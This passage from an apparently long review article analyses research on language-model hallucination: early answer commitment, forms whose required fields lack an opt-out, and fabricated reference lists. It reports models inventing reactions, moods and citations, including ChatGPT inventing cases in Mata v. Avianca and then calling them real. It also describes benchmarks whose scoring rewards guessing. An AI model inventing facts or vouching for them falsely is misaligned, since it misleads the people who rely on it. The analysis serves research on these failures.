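| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

The number of commitment failures rose along with their share of all errors, so the larger share is not just a result of larger models making fewer errors of other kinds.

The last column is more trustworthy. In roughly four-fifths of commitment failures, the first token fit the correct answer and the model went wrong afterwards, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favored "Adam Smith". Without these cases, the share for the largest Llama model falls from 47% to about 10%.

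Even then, the claim in the paper's subtitle that the models knew the answer is too strong. When the largest Qwen model began with a wrong token, that token typically had 1.65 times the probability of all the correct ones together, so the model was uncertain and favored a wrong answer. Adding up the probabilities of the different spellings before choosing would have corrected only about 2% of these cases in the two largest tuned models, so the Saint Basil example is not typical.

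*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* argues that instruction tuning makes wrong choices more decisive. Where the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models but stayed around 0.30 in the untuned ones. This is good evidence about decisiveness, but it does not explain why commitment failures become more common, since the largest untuned models also reached failure rates of 40 and 42%.

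The results probably should not be extended to longer answers, because the paper's figures for them differ widely. In the main text, wrong full-sentence answers had an average of 0.77 on the correct answer at the decisive token, but in an appendix on the same kind of experiment, the average is near zero.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Once a model has settled on an answer, the text that follows can do little to change it, so carelessness in that text may have fewer consequences. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reasoning is worse when a model settles early. They cut each solution at eleven evenly spaced points, from start to end, and forced the model to answer several times at each point. They measured the model's confidence as the share of these answers that matched its final answer.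 They called a solution *prematurely confident* if this share did not clearly rise over the course of the solution (a rank correlation with position below 0.4).

They ran two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini check the reasoning for contradictions, unsupported conclusions and other flaws. On common-sense questions, prematurely confident solutions had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. On questions from a law school admission test, the figures were 5.84 and 4.36. The differences were small on graduate-level science (2.78 and 2.50) and on multi-step stories such as murder mysteries (1.14 and 1.05).

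The pattern on the common-sense questions also held among correct answers, so the bad arguments behind wrong answers can't fully explain it. But a model may settle at once on the answer to an easy question and then explain it carelessly, in which case the early commitment would not have caused the flaws.

The flaw counts warrant some caution. One of the paper's examples is a question about which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might *not* like. The language model wrote that James would probably favor the option "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues treat this as a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning. But if James likes the control model, it is the wrong answer to a question about what he dislikes, so the language model was right to reject it.

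They also turned the measurement into a training method. During reinforcement learning, they cut each solution at six points and recorded the share c of forced answers that were correct. They then subtracted a penalty from the solution's reward signal, proportional to

0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

If the share rises evenly from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.70, which amounts to a bonus. The sum is zero if the forced answers are correct at all six points or wrong at all six. The method therefore favors solutions that progress towards the correct answer, but it adds no penalty for settling immediately on a wrong answer and staying there.

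The new method worked best on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as (467 + 524) − 55 = 936. On a hard version, a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way solved 19.1% of the puzzles on the first try, while one trained with the new method solved 61.1%. The share of solutions with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

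Some of the gain on the hard puzzles came from rewarding partial progress in solutions that ended up wrong. When Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to correct solutions, accuracy still rose by 24 points, so discouraging early confidence helped on its own. Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy on science questions rose by 3 to 6 points. On AIME, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or two more problems out of 30.

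Before any of this training, larger Qwen3 models were prematurely confident more often than smaller ones on chemistry questions. This may be a flaw that grows with model size, or larger models may be able to produce more of the correct answers straight away.

### Early answers, right and wrong

In other measurements, models often settled earlier on correct answers than on wrong ones. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that 65 to 67% of the reasoning in correct solutions came after the model settled on its answer, compared with 59% in wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison task, the lead averaged 33 tokens for correct answers and 19 for wrong ones, though only eight answers were wrong.

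Early commitment seems to account for a minority of wrong answers. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about a multiple-choice question on a picture and got it wrong. The model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of these cases. In the rest, it was still changing its preference in the second half.

Continuing can make a model less likely to be right even when the forecast of its final result is steady. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance of being right if the model stops now from the chance if it continues. Suppose these are 90% and 60%. A perfect forecast of the final result is already 60%, and on average it will stay there, because any predictable change would already be included in it. Tracking that forecast therefore would not reveal the 30 points lost by continuing.

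*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a small preliminary study, is more relevant to the question of templates. In its task, the model had to get a car to a car wash. In one response, the model reasoned at length without settling how the car would get there, then filled in a fixed answer template with "Action: Walk to the car wash."

Letting the model reason seemed to help at first. Between 45 and 95% of responses were wrong, depending on the condition. But 31 responses had reached the length limit before the reasoning ended, so they contained no answer to score. With a higher limit, 85 to 100% were wrong. In recommending a walk to the car wash, the model drew a bad conclusion from facts it had rather than making up a fact.

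## Required form fields with no place for missing information

Forms allow a cleaner experiment because an experimenter can remove a fact from the input but keep the field for it. Usman, who tested the untranscribed support call, did this with thirteen models in July 2026. The main test used forty social media posts on topics such as health claims, city policy and personal finance. Each post came with its numbers of likes and replies, for example 12,400 and 870, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting.

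The models answered in three formats: two to four sentences of prose, a form in which every field had an opt-out (either "insufficient_evidence" or null), and a form with required fields only. The required fields were a sentiment from a fixed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote. Since there were no replies to read, any concrete statement about them was invented. A program checked the forms for such statements, and a language model checked the prose.

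| Model | Type | Prose: invented | Form with opt-outs: invented | Required fields only: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | commercial | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | commercial | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | commercial | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | commercial | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | open | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | open | 92% | 98% | 100% |
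| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | open | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | open | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | open | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus filled in each form 53 times.

### One dramatic change among thirteen models

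GPT-5.5 invented content in one of forty prose answers, in none of the forms with opt-outs, and in every form without them. Since it invented nothing when the forms had opt-outs, it invented content in the other forms because they lacked opt-outs, not just because it was filling in a form.

The form with opt-outs also hints that evidence may be missing, since it lists "insufficient_evidence" as a choice. In a smaller test, Usman made the hint stronger by telling models not to infer sentiment and to say explicitly when there was no reaction data. GPT-5.5 still invented content in all ten of its forms that had only required fields. The instruction apparently wasn't enough without a place in the form to report missing information.

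Answering before reasoning probably doesn't explain the result either. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, so it could work out that the replies were missing before it wrote the first field. But the request for a form was in the prompt from the start. Usman did not test asking for the form only after the model had read the post, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that would have helped.

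Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but the other rows support that conclusion much less. Eight of the nine open models already invented content in 82 to 100% of their prose answers, and only Gemma 4 E4B started lower, at 65%. The average across all nine rose from 91% in prose to 100% with required fields, so the form had little room to increase the rate.

When given a form with opt-outs, the smaller Gemma model invented more than it did in prose, while the larger one invented less. Usman writes that all nine open models ignore the opt-out, but the larger Gemma used it 40% of the time.

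Among Anthropic's models, Sonnet's fall from 98% to 90% could be due to chance. Haiku invented content in about half of its answers when it had the option to decline politely, but in none when that option was removed, because it then refused to fill in the form. Opus mostly refused too. Only one of the thirteen models therefore went from almost complete honesty to constant invention.

The prose figures also seem sensitive to wording. In an earlier framing of the task, Usman found invented details in 39% of prose answers, and the instruction not to infer sentiment cut that to 4%. The thirteen models in the table average 75%.

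### How software removes an answer

In the main test the form was only a request in the prompt, which is why Haiku could refuse it. Commercial services can also enforce a form through constrained decoding. If A is the set of tokens that the schema allows at a given step, the software gives each token v in A a new probability:

p′(v) = p(v) / ∑ᵤ∈A p(u)

Suppose a model gives "no data" a probability of 98% in a sentiment field and "mixed" 1.2%, and the schema forbids only "no data". The allowed answers add up to 0.02, so "mixed" rises to 0.012 / 0.02, or 60%. (The numbers are invented, and each answer counts as one token.)

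Each remaining answer is now fifty times as likely, although the model has received no new information about the replies. The rate of invention would still be 100% if "no data" had started at a probability of 10% or 99.9%. An enforced closed list with no opt-out determines that rate, so the rate is not evidence about the model's honesty.

Most answers take several tokens, and the software checks them one at a time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that the software blocks only tokens that would immediately break the rules, without considering where the remaining ones lead. This can distort an answer further. Suppose the list allows "positive", "negative" and "no strong view", and the model gives 98% to "no data", 1.2% to "negative", 0.7% to "positive" and 0.1% to "no strong view". The software allows "no" because one of the choices begins with it, so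 the model writes it about 98% of the time. The software then blocks "data" and allows only "strong", so the recorded answer is that people have no strong view, which the model had given a probability of 0.1%.

Rescaling whole answers instead of single tokens would give "no strong view" a probability of 5%. Computing this exactly is infeasible, but Lee and colleagues describe several methods that approximate it. None of them would allow the answer "no data", because the list does not contain it.

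### Opt-outs that models leave unused

The lack of an opt-out for missing information does not fully explain why models invent details. Usman tested five open models with constrained decoding and found that they invented content in 98 to 100% of forms when the enforced schema had no opt-out, and in 100% when it had one.

The forms had four fields. No model ever used the opt-out on three of them (sentiment, themes and the representative reaction), and models used it twelve times on the fourth, the level of controversy. (The text gives a total of 203 trials, but the table lists five models with 40 trials each, or 200.) Rescaling cannot explain why models opted out so rarely, because "insufficient_evidence" was among the allowed answers and they chose others.

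Usman interprets the pattern as selective, with the models detecting the opt-out and using it only where doing so had no downside. Twelve cases are limited evidence for that. Nine came from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never used the opt-out, so the test doesn't show that they detected it. A level of controversy may also be harder to guess from a count of likes than a mood is.

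The twelve cases fit poorly with the idea that models invent details to stay consistent. In a typical case, the model labeled the sentiment positive, listed three themes and quoted a reaction that nobody had written. "Low controversy" would have fit easily with those answers, but the model reported insufficient evidence.

A model can leave an opt-out unused even when it can recognise that information is missing, as Phi-4 shows. It never chose the permitted opt-out in forty enforced forms. But in the test without enforcement, its rate of invention fell from 100% to 0% when Usman told it not to infer sentiment. It filled the required fields with null, which the form did not offer. Combining an instruction with a permitted opt-out might therefore prevent invention in some models that ignore the opt-out alone.

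*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that some models fill in fields they are free to leave empty. The study gave models search tools run by outside companies. When a tool showed all twenty of its input fields, some models filled in fields whose values they could not know, such as the code that tells the server which page of results to return. Two models did this in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67), and five others in none of 72. One model entered an asterisk in every field it could see. The tasks needed three fields, but the models filled in 5.4 on average. When the models were shown only the three relevant fields, the average fell to exactly 3.

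A model that is allowed to abstain can also misjudge when to do so. In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 3,182 questions about products sold in livestreams, after removing or contradicting some of the evidence. The answer form had a field for abstaining and another for the state of the evidence: complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient, or in conflict. The model that chose the right answer most often, in 86.83% of cases, named the right state in only 38.50%. Always writing "incomplete but sufficient" would have been correct in 54%. Some of these errors don't lead to an invented answer, though, such as confusing complete evidence with incomplete but sufficient evidence.

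Shan and colleagues then trained models on pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence. The training penalised answering without enough evidence more heavily than abstaining unnecessarily. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, it reduced unsupported values and citations of missing sources without making the models abstain too often overall. Training can therefore teach a model to use an opt-out, at least on the kind of question used in training.

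### Closed choices and free text

Usman's second test used twenty support tickets with details such as the call's length, its priority and the number of previous contacts. In one version, the message read "call audio not transcribed", while the control version included the transcript.

For GPT-5.5 the earlier pattern returned: no inventions in prose, none in the form with opt-outs, and at least one in every form with required fields only. The individual fields give a milder picture. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, a choice from a fixed list, in 20 of 20 forms. It invented complaints in 3 and a quote in none. In the quote field, which took free text, it wrote that no quote was available. (The paper's abstract says that the model quotes customers it never heard, which these figures contradict.)

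In 17 of the 20 forms, the model invented only one word, the customer's mood. It had some basis for the guess, since a customer who has called three times before about a high-priority problem may well be frustrated. In prose the model could have written "probably frustrated", but the fixed list had no option for expressing that uncertainty. A free-text field works as an unofficial opt-out, so Usman recommends checking schemas for required fields that have a closed set of choices and no opt-out.

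The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. When the form had only required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned its own small form with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when the transcript was present, so the refusals were a response to the missing transcript rather than to the form itself.

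Sonnet invented reactions to 90% of the posts. Usman suggests that Sonnet was trained to treat inventing a customer's words as worse than characterising a crowd. A simpler explanation is that Sonnet may have overlooked the missing replies, because the posts came without any note about them, whereas the ticket stated that the call had not been transcribed. Adding "reply text not available" to the posts would help to decide between the two explanations.

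The jump from 2% to 100% in GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance, and it also appeared in the ticket test. But a single author ran both tests, using synthetic inputs, and no other team appears to have repeated them. The results on written instructions come from only ten trials per model, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

Usman also reached the commercial models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these could only have weakened the effect. That is not obvious, because the makers of a coding tool have good reason to instruct the model to deliver the requested format, which could strengthen the effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to all four commercial models, and how those behave is unknown.

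### What a refusal costs

Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing details by breaking the format. Software that expects a form will usually treat a paragraph of explanation as an error, so a developer may see a crash even though the model behaved well. In the test with posts, only GPT-5.5 with opt-outs avoided both inventing details and breaking the form.

OpenAI's service puts safety refusals in a separate part of the reply, where software can detect them. For input that doesn't fit the schema, the guide instead suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence. Usman's test of written instructions gives reason to doubt that this will work when the schema doesn't allow empty values.

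A 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, describes a more reliable design. A developer had found garbage in a field meant for an email address, and one reply recommended allowing either the ordinary form or one labelled "insufficient_info". The label lets software distinguish a missing answer from a real one. Opus invented a similar form for itself.

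Developers can also remove opt-outs without meaning to. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, the company's Java software development kit marks every field as required when it builds a schema from a program's own data types, even if the developer has labelled a field optional. OpenAI's example of an optional temperature unit includes null among the permitted types but lists only "F" and "C" as permitted values. Under the usual rules for schemas, that list would exclude null, so anyone who copies the example into other software may lose the opt-out.

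### Tests that reward a filled field

Some tests instruct models to fill in required fields even when the information is missing. In *SO-Bench*, a test from Apple, models extract information from pictures into forms (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The instructions tell the model never to hallucinate values, but they also specify what to enter in a required field when the picture lacks the information: a number sign for text, 0 for a number, "false" for a yes/no field, 1 January 1970 for a date, and the first option on the list for a closed choice. Null is permitted only where the schema explicitly allows it.

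These rules make the output predictable, and anyone who sees a number sign will recognise a placeholder. The other defaults are more dangerous because whoever reads the form cannot tell them from findings. If a form for restaurant menus has a required field for whether a dish contains nuts, and the menu doesn't mention nuts, a model following the rules will enter "false". If a sentiment field lists "positive" first, the model will label a picture that expresses no opinion as "positive".

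Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they produced the reference answers and the training data, so a model scores well by following them. In their reinforcement learning, a readable form earns

R = α × F²

where F is the share of fields that match the reference. The factor α is 1 if the form obeys the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. Take a simple form with ten required fields, one of which the picture leaves open. A model that gets nine right and puts the first listed option in the tenth earns 1. A model that gets nine right and writes null in the tenth earns 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65. The score also counts only how much of the reference a model reproduces, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add many extra fields and still do well.

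Two other benchmarks, both named ExtractBench, score missing values differently from invented ones. The one for complex extraction, *ExtractBench* (2026), counts omitted values and invented values as different kinds of error. The one for business documents, *ExtractBench* (2026), counts null as correct when the field is blank in the document and an invented value as wrong.

Even the scoring for business documents can reward guessing. If the document does contain a value, null and a wrong value receive the same score. Let q be the chance that the field is really blank and r the chance that a guess would be right. Null then scores q on average and a guess scores r, so guessing gives the higher expected score whenever r is greater than q. To discourage such guesses, the scoring would have to penalize a wrong value more than a null. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about grading more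 broadly.

In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) found a similar problem in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests models that use tools over several turns of conversation. In two of its four categories, one turn lacks something the model needs. For example, the user might ask it to buy a stock without saying which one. According to the official description, the model should ask, but the scoring skips that turn, and the scripted user never answers questions.

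Liu and Han compared 223 turns in which something was missing with matching turns in which nothing was. They scored whether a model acted when it could and held back when it should, so a model that always acted or always asked would score 50%. GPT-5.4 ranked first of seven models with 80.7%, but the official score ranked it sixth on the same items. When the researchers added a line to its instructions telling it to act and not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in the quality of its decisions. GPT-5.4 now acted in 22.8% of cases where the user had left out a value, up from 11.4%, so tuning a model to the official score would train it to guess.

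### Writing prose first

One possible remedy is to let a model answer in prose and convert the answer into a form afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this with six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats. Answering in prose first significantly improved accuracy over writing straight into the format in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. Letting the model reason privately before writing the form improved accuracy in 43 combinations but lowered it in 11.

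Most of the loss from formatting came from asking for a format, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that elaborate instructions did more damage than a light technical constraint. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% in free text, 51% when the software only guaranteed valid formatting, and 34% with a long written schema. The difference between the first two results could be chance. Three newer commercial models in Lee and colleagues' tests lost little or nothing when asked for a format without enforcement.

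Enforcement can still fail badly in some cases. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, a format that marks each field with tags, it often skipped the calculation. In one answer field, it wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Its accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for its predecessor on the same prompt.

A model can also commit to an answer too early when it writes free text. On the logic puzzles, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-text answers with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues. The early entries led to further errors. When it was given a form with a reasoning field before the answer field, it worked through the clues first and its accuracy rose. Putting the reasoning before the answer mattered more here than whether the model used a form or free text.

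All these problems had answers, so the experiments measure accuracy and not the invention of missing details. Writing prose first would probably not help when a required field has no opt-out. GPT-5.5 could write that there is no reply data, but it would still have to enter "positive", "negative" or "mixed" in the form. Writing prose first would probably not help models that already invent reactions in prose either, since they would copy the inventions into the form. It might help Gemma 4 E4B, which was honest in 35% of its prose answers but in only 8% of its forms with opt-outs. The model might carry the honesty of its prose into the form, provided that the form has a place for "insufficient evidence".

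## Requests for a list of references

A reference has slots for the authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference that published the work) and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for an article. Citation styles have a convention for works without a date, but none for a study whose authors the writer can't remember.

Each slot is easy to fill plausibly, because a research field has its own vocabulary, its well-known names and a few major venues. In research on language models, for example, "Vaswani" is a likely author and NeurIPS, a large conference, a likely venue, as Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, point out. If the authors come first, a model that writes a reference from memory gives it the probability

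P(reference | topic) = P(authors | topic) × P(title | topic, authors) × P(venue, year | topic, authors, title)

Every factor can be high even if no such paper exists. A reference is correct only if all its parts belong to the same publication, and nothing in the calculation requires that.

Models seem to find the author slot of a reference harder to fill correctly than the title slot. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics without web access. They checked the references against OpenAlex, a free catalogue of publications, and gave doubtful cases to another model that could search the web. When asked for fifteen references, the models got the title right in 11 to 40% of them, depending on the model, but the authors in only 3 to 13%. Many of the wrong references therefore paired a real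 paper's title with the wrong authors, which is closer to misremembering a paper than to inventing one.

### Asking for citations

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for the most influential papers or the most significant recent ones on 101 topics in engineering, medicine, climate science and AI. Of the 69,557 citations in the study, the share that could not be confirmed in three scholarly databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' 3,030 plain explanations of the same topics contained no formal citations. Naser concludes that the prompt causes fabricated citations, rather than an intrinsic tendency of the models.

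The explanations can't support that conclusion, because an answer without citations can't contain false ones, whatever the model would have done if it had cited something. The prompts for these answers also told the models twice not to cite anything, so the result mainly shows that the models followed an instruction. A better control would let the model decide whether to cite and count every kind of false statement.

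The rates depend heavily on how strictly one matches a citation to a database record. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58% of the citations that failed scored from 65 to 79, and 71 of the 75 checked from this group were real. Accepting citations with these scores lowers the hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the failed citations resembled nothing in the databases.

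Under the study's strict threshold, 74.1% of citations failed when the prompt asked for recent works and 55.0% when it asked for seminal ones. The rate across all 69,557 citations was 41.7%, lower than both, so the two figures must be based on fewer citations. Naser does not state how many.

The study's third kind of request, in which the models chose five papers from a list in the prompt, probably explains the difference. The number of topics and repetitions implies 606 requests per model for papers from memory, and the total number of answers leaves another 606 for choosing from a list. A model that gave eight papers from memory (the required minimum) and five from a list each time would produce 7,878 citations. Three of the ten models produced between 7,745 and 7,976.

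If the totals do include these choices, the rates for individual models understate how often they invent references from memory, because a model that copies from a list has little opportunity to invent. The figures of 74.1% and 55.0% would then be closer to what a user can expect, at least under the strict threshold. The published statistics don't show whether the totals include these choices, because the paper's chi-squared value fits about 23,000 citations if the two groups were equally large, while its effect size fits the full 69,557.

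If the citation count includes papers chosen from supplied lists, that would also change how to interpret the results for GPT-5-mini, the most accurate model. It gave only 3,555 citations, about three per answer, though the prompts asked for eight or five. Naser suggests that its training may have taught it to cite only when confident. But if it chose five papers from every supplied list, it gave fewer than one per request from memory, and its low error rate would mostly reflect copying.

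The comparison between recent and seminal works is more robust, since all ten models did worse on recent works, by 12 to 24 points. Seminal works appear in many training documents, while recent ones appear in few or none. Failure rates also differed by field, probably for the same reason, with 26.6% in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering.

A request for references may affect both the kind of errors a model makes and how many it makes. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims about concepts.

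With an average of nine documents per system, this evidence is only suggestive. A strict requirement can also reduce the number of real works that satisfy it, so a model may fail because it learned of no suitable paper in training rather than because of the strict wording itself. Unsupported claims and false references are different units, so adding them up can't show which kind of prompt produced the more reliable document.

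Both kinds of error appear in one ChatGPT conversation from the 2023 court case *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer for a passenger suing an airline asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. According to Judge Kevin Castel's sanctions order, ChatGPT first asserted that the bankruptcy had paused it, without citing any cases. When the lawyer then asked for case law and typed "show me more cases", ChatGPT invented some, including their courts and volume numbers.

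When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written under the invented names. One supposed appeals court opinion, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts with a wrongful death claim, switches to a different man who was denied boarding by the airline, and breaks off without a conclusion. It also cites other nonexistent decisions. The made-up case name had become a template for an opinion, much as a wrong "No" in the prime number experiments became a template for a factorization.

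### Asking for a longer list

Chen and colleagues asked each model for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references. The share of fully correct references fell as the lists grew. These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Fully correct: 5 | 10 | 15 | Title correct: 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6.8% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 55.2% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 5.0% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 57.1% | 42.1% | 32.5% |
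| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 5.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.1% |

Multiplying the share of fully correct references by the length of the list gives an average of 0.34 correct references in the first model's lists of five and 0.47 in its lists of fifteen. Tripling the length therefore added about 0.13 correct references and nearly ten flawed ones. The model did better on titles alone, with 2.8 correct titles in the short list and 5.2 in the long one, but the number of wrong titles still rose from 2.2 to 9.8.

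A falling average does not mean that a longer request makes each entry worse. Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate, and that accuracy dropped sharply at the third and then stayed about level. Suppose the first two entries are correct with probability a and all later ones with probability b, regardless of how many the user requests. The expected share of correct entries in a list of N is then

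b + 2(a − b) / N

This falls as N grows even though no single entry becomes less reliable. One can estimate a and b from the lists of 5 and 10, then predict the result for 15. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the formula gives 3.7%, and the actual figure is 3.1%. The prediction is within 0.7 points for all nine models. Nearly all of the decline in fully correct references could therefore come from adding weaker entries after two better ones.

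Chen and colleagues take the drop after the second entry as a sign that models use up their most reliable memories first. Snowballing, in which each false reference makes the next more likely, seems a weaker explanation because the error rate levelled off, when it should probably have kept rising down the list.

Running out of papers it can recall explains why the model gets the later entries wrong, but not why it writes them. A person who could recall two papers might list two and stop. The request for a certain number leads the model to continue. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since memory limits how many entries the model can fill correctly and the request determines how many it fills.

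Training to follow users' requests doesn't seem necessary for this behavior. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has not had that training, produced slightly fewer fully correct references than its instruction-tuned version. This is some evidence against explaining the behavior as a habit of pleasing users, although both versions had to answer in a fixed format with slots for all five parts of a reference.

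Chen and colleagues asked models for references in eight citation styles, such as APA and Chicago, and found that the style had no measurable effect on accuracy. But the models entered every reference into the same five fields, so they never had to write one in the style's own layout. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the shape of a template matters.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect of list length on the share of false references. They asked thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and DeepSeek, for 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science and counted a reference as false if they could not find its title. The average share was 53.25% in lists of 10, 53.05% in lists of 20 and 53.72% in lists of 30. They infer that false references result from limited bibliographic knowledge and not from the number of references requested.

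The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the decline that Chen and colleagues measured came between 5 and 10 references, and Xu and colleagues started at 10. Averaged over the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested, the share of correct titles was 44.7% in lists of 5, 35.6% in lists of 10 and 30.1% in lists of 15. Some conflict remains, because the formula above, applied to titles, predicts a further drop of about 6 points between 10 and 30 references, which Xu and colleagues did not see.

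The choice of models may explain why the average stayed flat. The nine open models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and a larger model may know enough papers on a topic to list thirty without running out. DeepSeek, the best of the thirteen, gave false references only 14% of the time. The average also hides differences between models. GPT-5's share of false references rose from 44% in lists of 10 to 57% in lists of 30.

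Nor does the flat average rule out pressure to fill the list. The prompt told the models three times to provide exactly the requested number. It also ruled out an empty list, apologies and any text outside the form. A model could enter null for a missing DOI or web link, but the authors, title, venue and year were required. The obligation to fill every slot was the same at all three lengths, so the experiment varied the number of slots and not the pressure. (The prompt also asked for "realistic and credible references", which a model might take as permission to make them up.)

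None of these studies compared a demand for an exact number of references with a request for only those the model is sure of. That comparison would help separate the effect of pressure to reach a number from the effect of the model's memory. Naser's prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. These instructions conflict whenever a model is sure of fewer than eight. Most of the ten models gave roughly the full number anyway.

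### Checking references

A reference can be looked up, unlike a customer's mood on an untranscribed call. Xu and colleagues built a program that searches for a title in academic databases and then on the web, and flags the reference if it finds no title at least 90% similar. They checked 400 flagged references from the models' lists by hand and found that 392 of the flags were justified.

The program did much worse on published papers. Among 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers, it flagged 2,530, which sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing. Only 739 of those, or 29%, were invalid. False references are far rarer in published papers than in a model's answers, so most flags are false alarms even when the false alarm rate is low. Automatic checking therefore works best on text that a model has just written, before anyone mixes it with references from other sources.

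A title search also misses the most common error, a real title with the wrong authors. In the lists that Chen and colleagues collected, the authors were wrong far more often than the title.

Asking a model to check references is less reliable than looking them up. In *Mata*, ChatGPT told the lawyer that the invented cases were real. Xu and colleagues gave their thirteen models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, with web search on, and the models judged only 38% correctly. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so something besides a lack of knowledge probably lowered the score. Replies that the software could not read may have counted as errors.

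Repeating a question is an easy way to check references without a database. Naser asked each question three times and found that only 28.6% of the citations a model gave once were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was even more informative. Only 16.5% of titles given by a single model were real, compared with 95.6% of those given by three or more. This fits the memory explanation, since models repeat well-known works but invent different ones each time.

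Both filters discard obscure but real papers. The figures may also be too favorable. If they include the papers that models chose from supplied lists, some of the agreement comes from several models copying the same real titles.

The model's internal state might provide another warning. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B to distinguish correct from incorrect entries in each field, and reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. (AUC is the probability that the probe rates a random incorrect entry as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.) Naser reached 0.876 with a classifier that saw only the text of each citation and relied on cues such as the number of authors, because false citations tend to have fewer. The probes may therefore have picked up similar cues, rather than an internal signal that the entry was invented.

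Acting on the internal signal has had modest results so far. When Chen and colleagues switched off 224 neurons associated with false titles, title accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, a gain of six or seven titles in a test of about 100 references. Switching off the neurons associated with false venues lowered venue accuracy.

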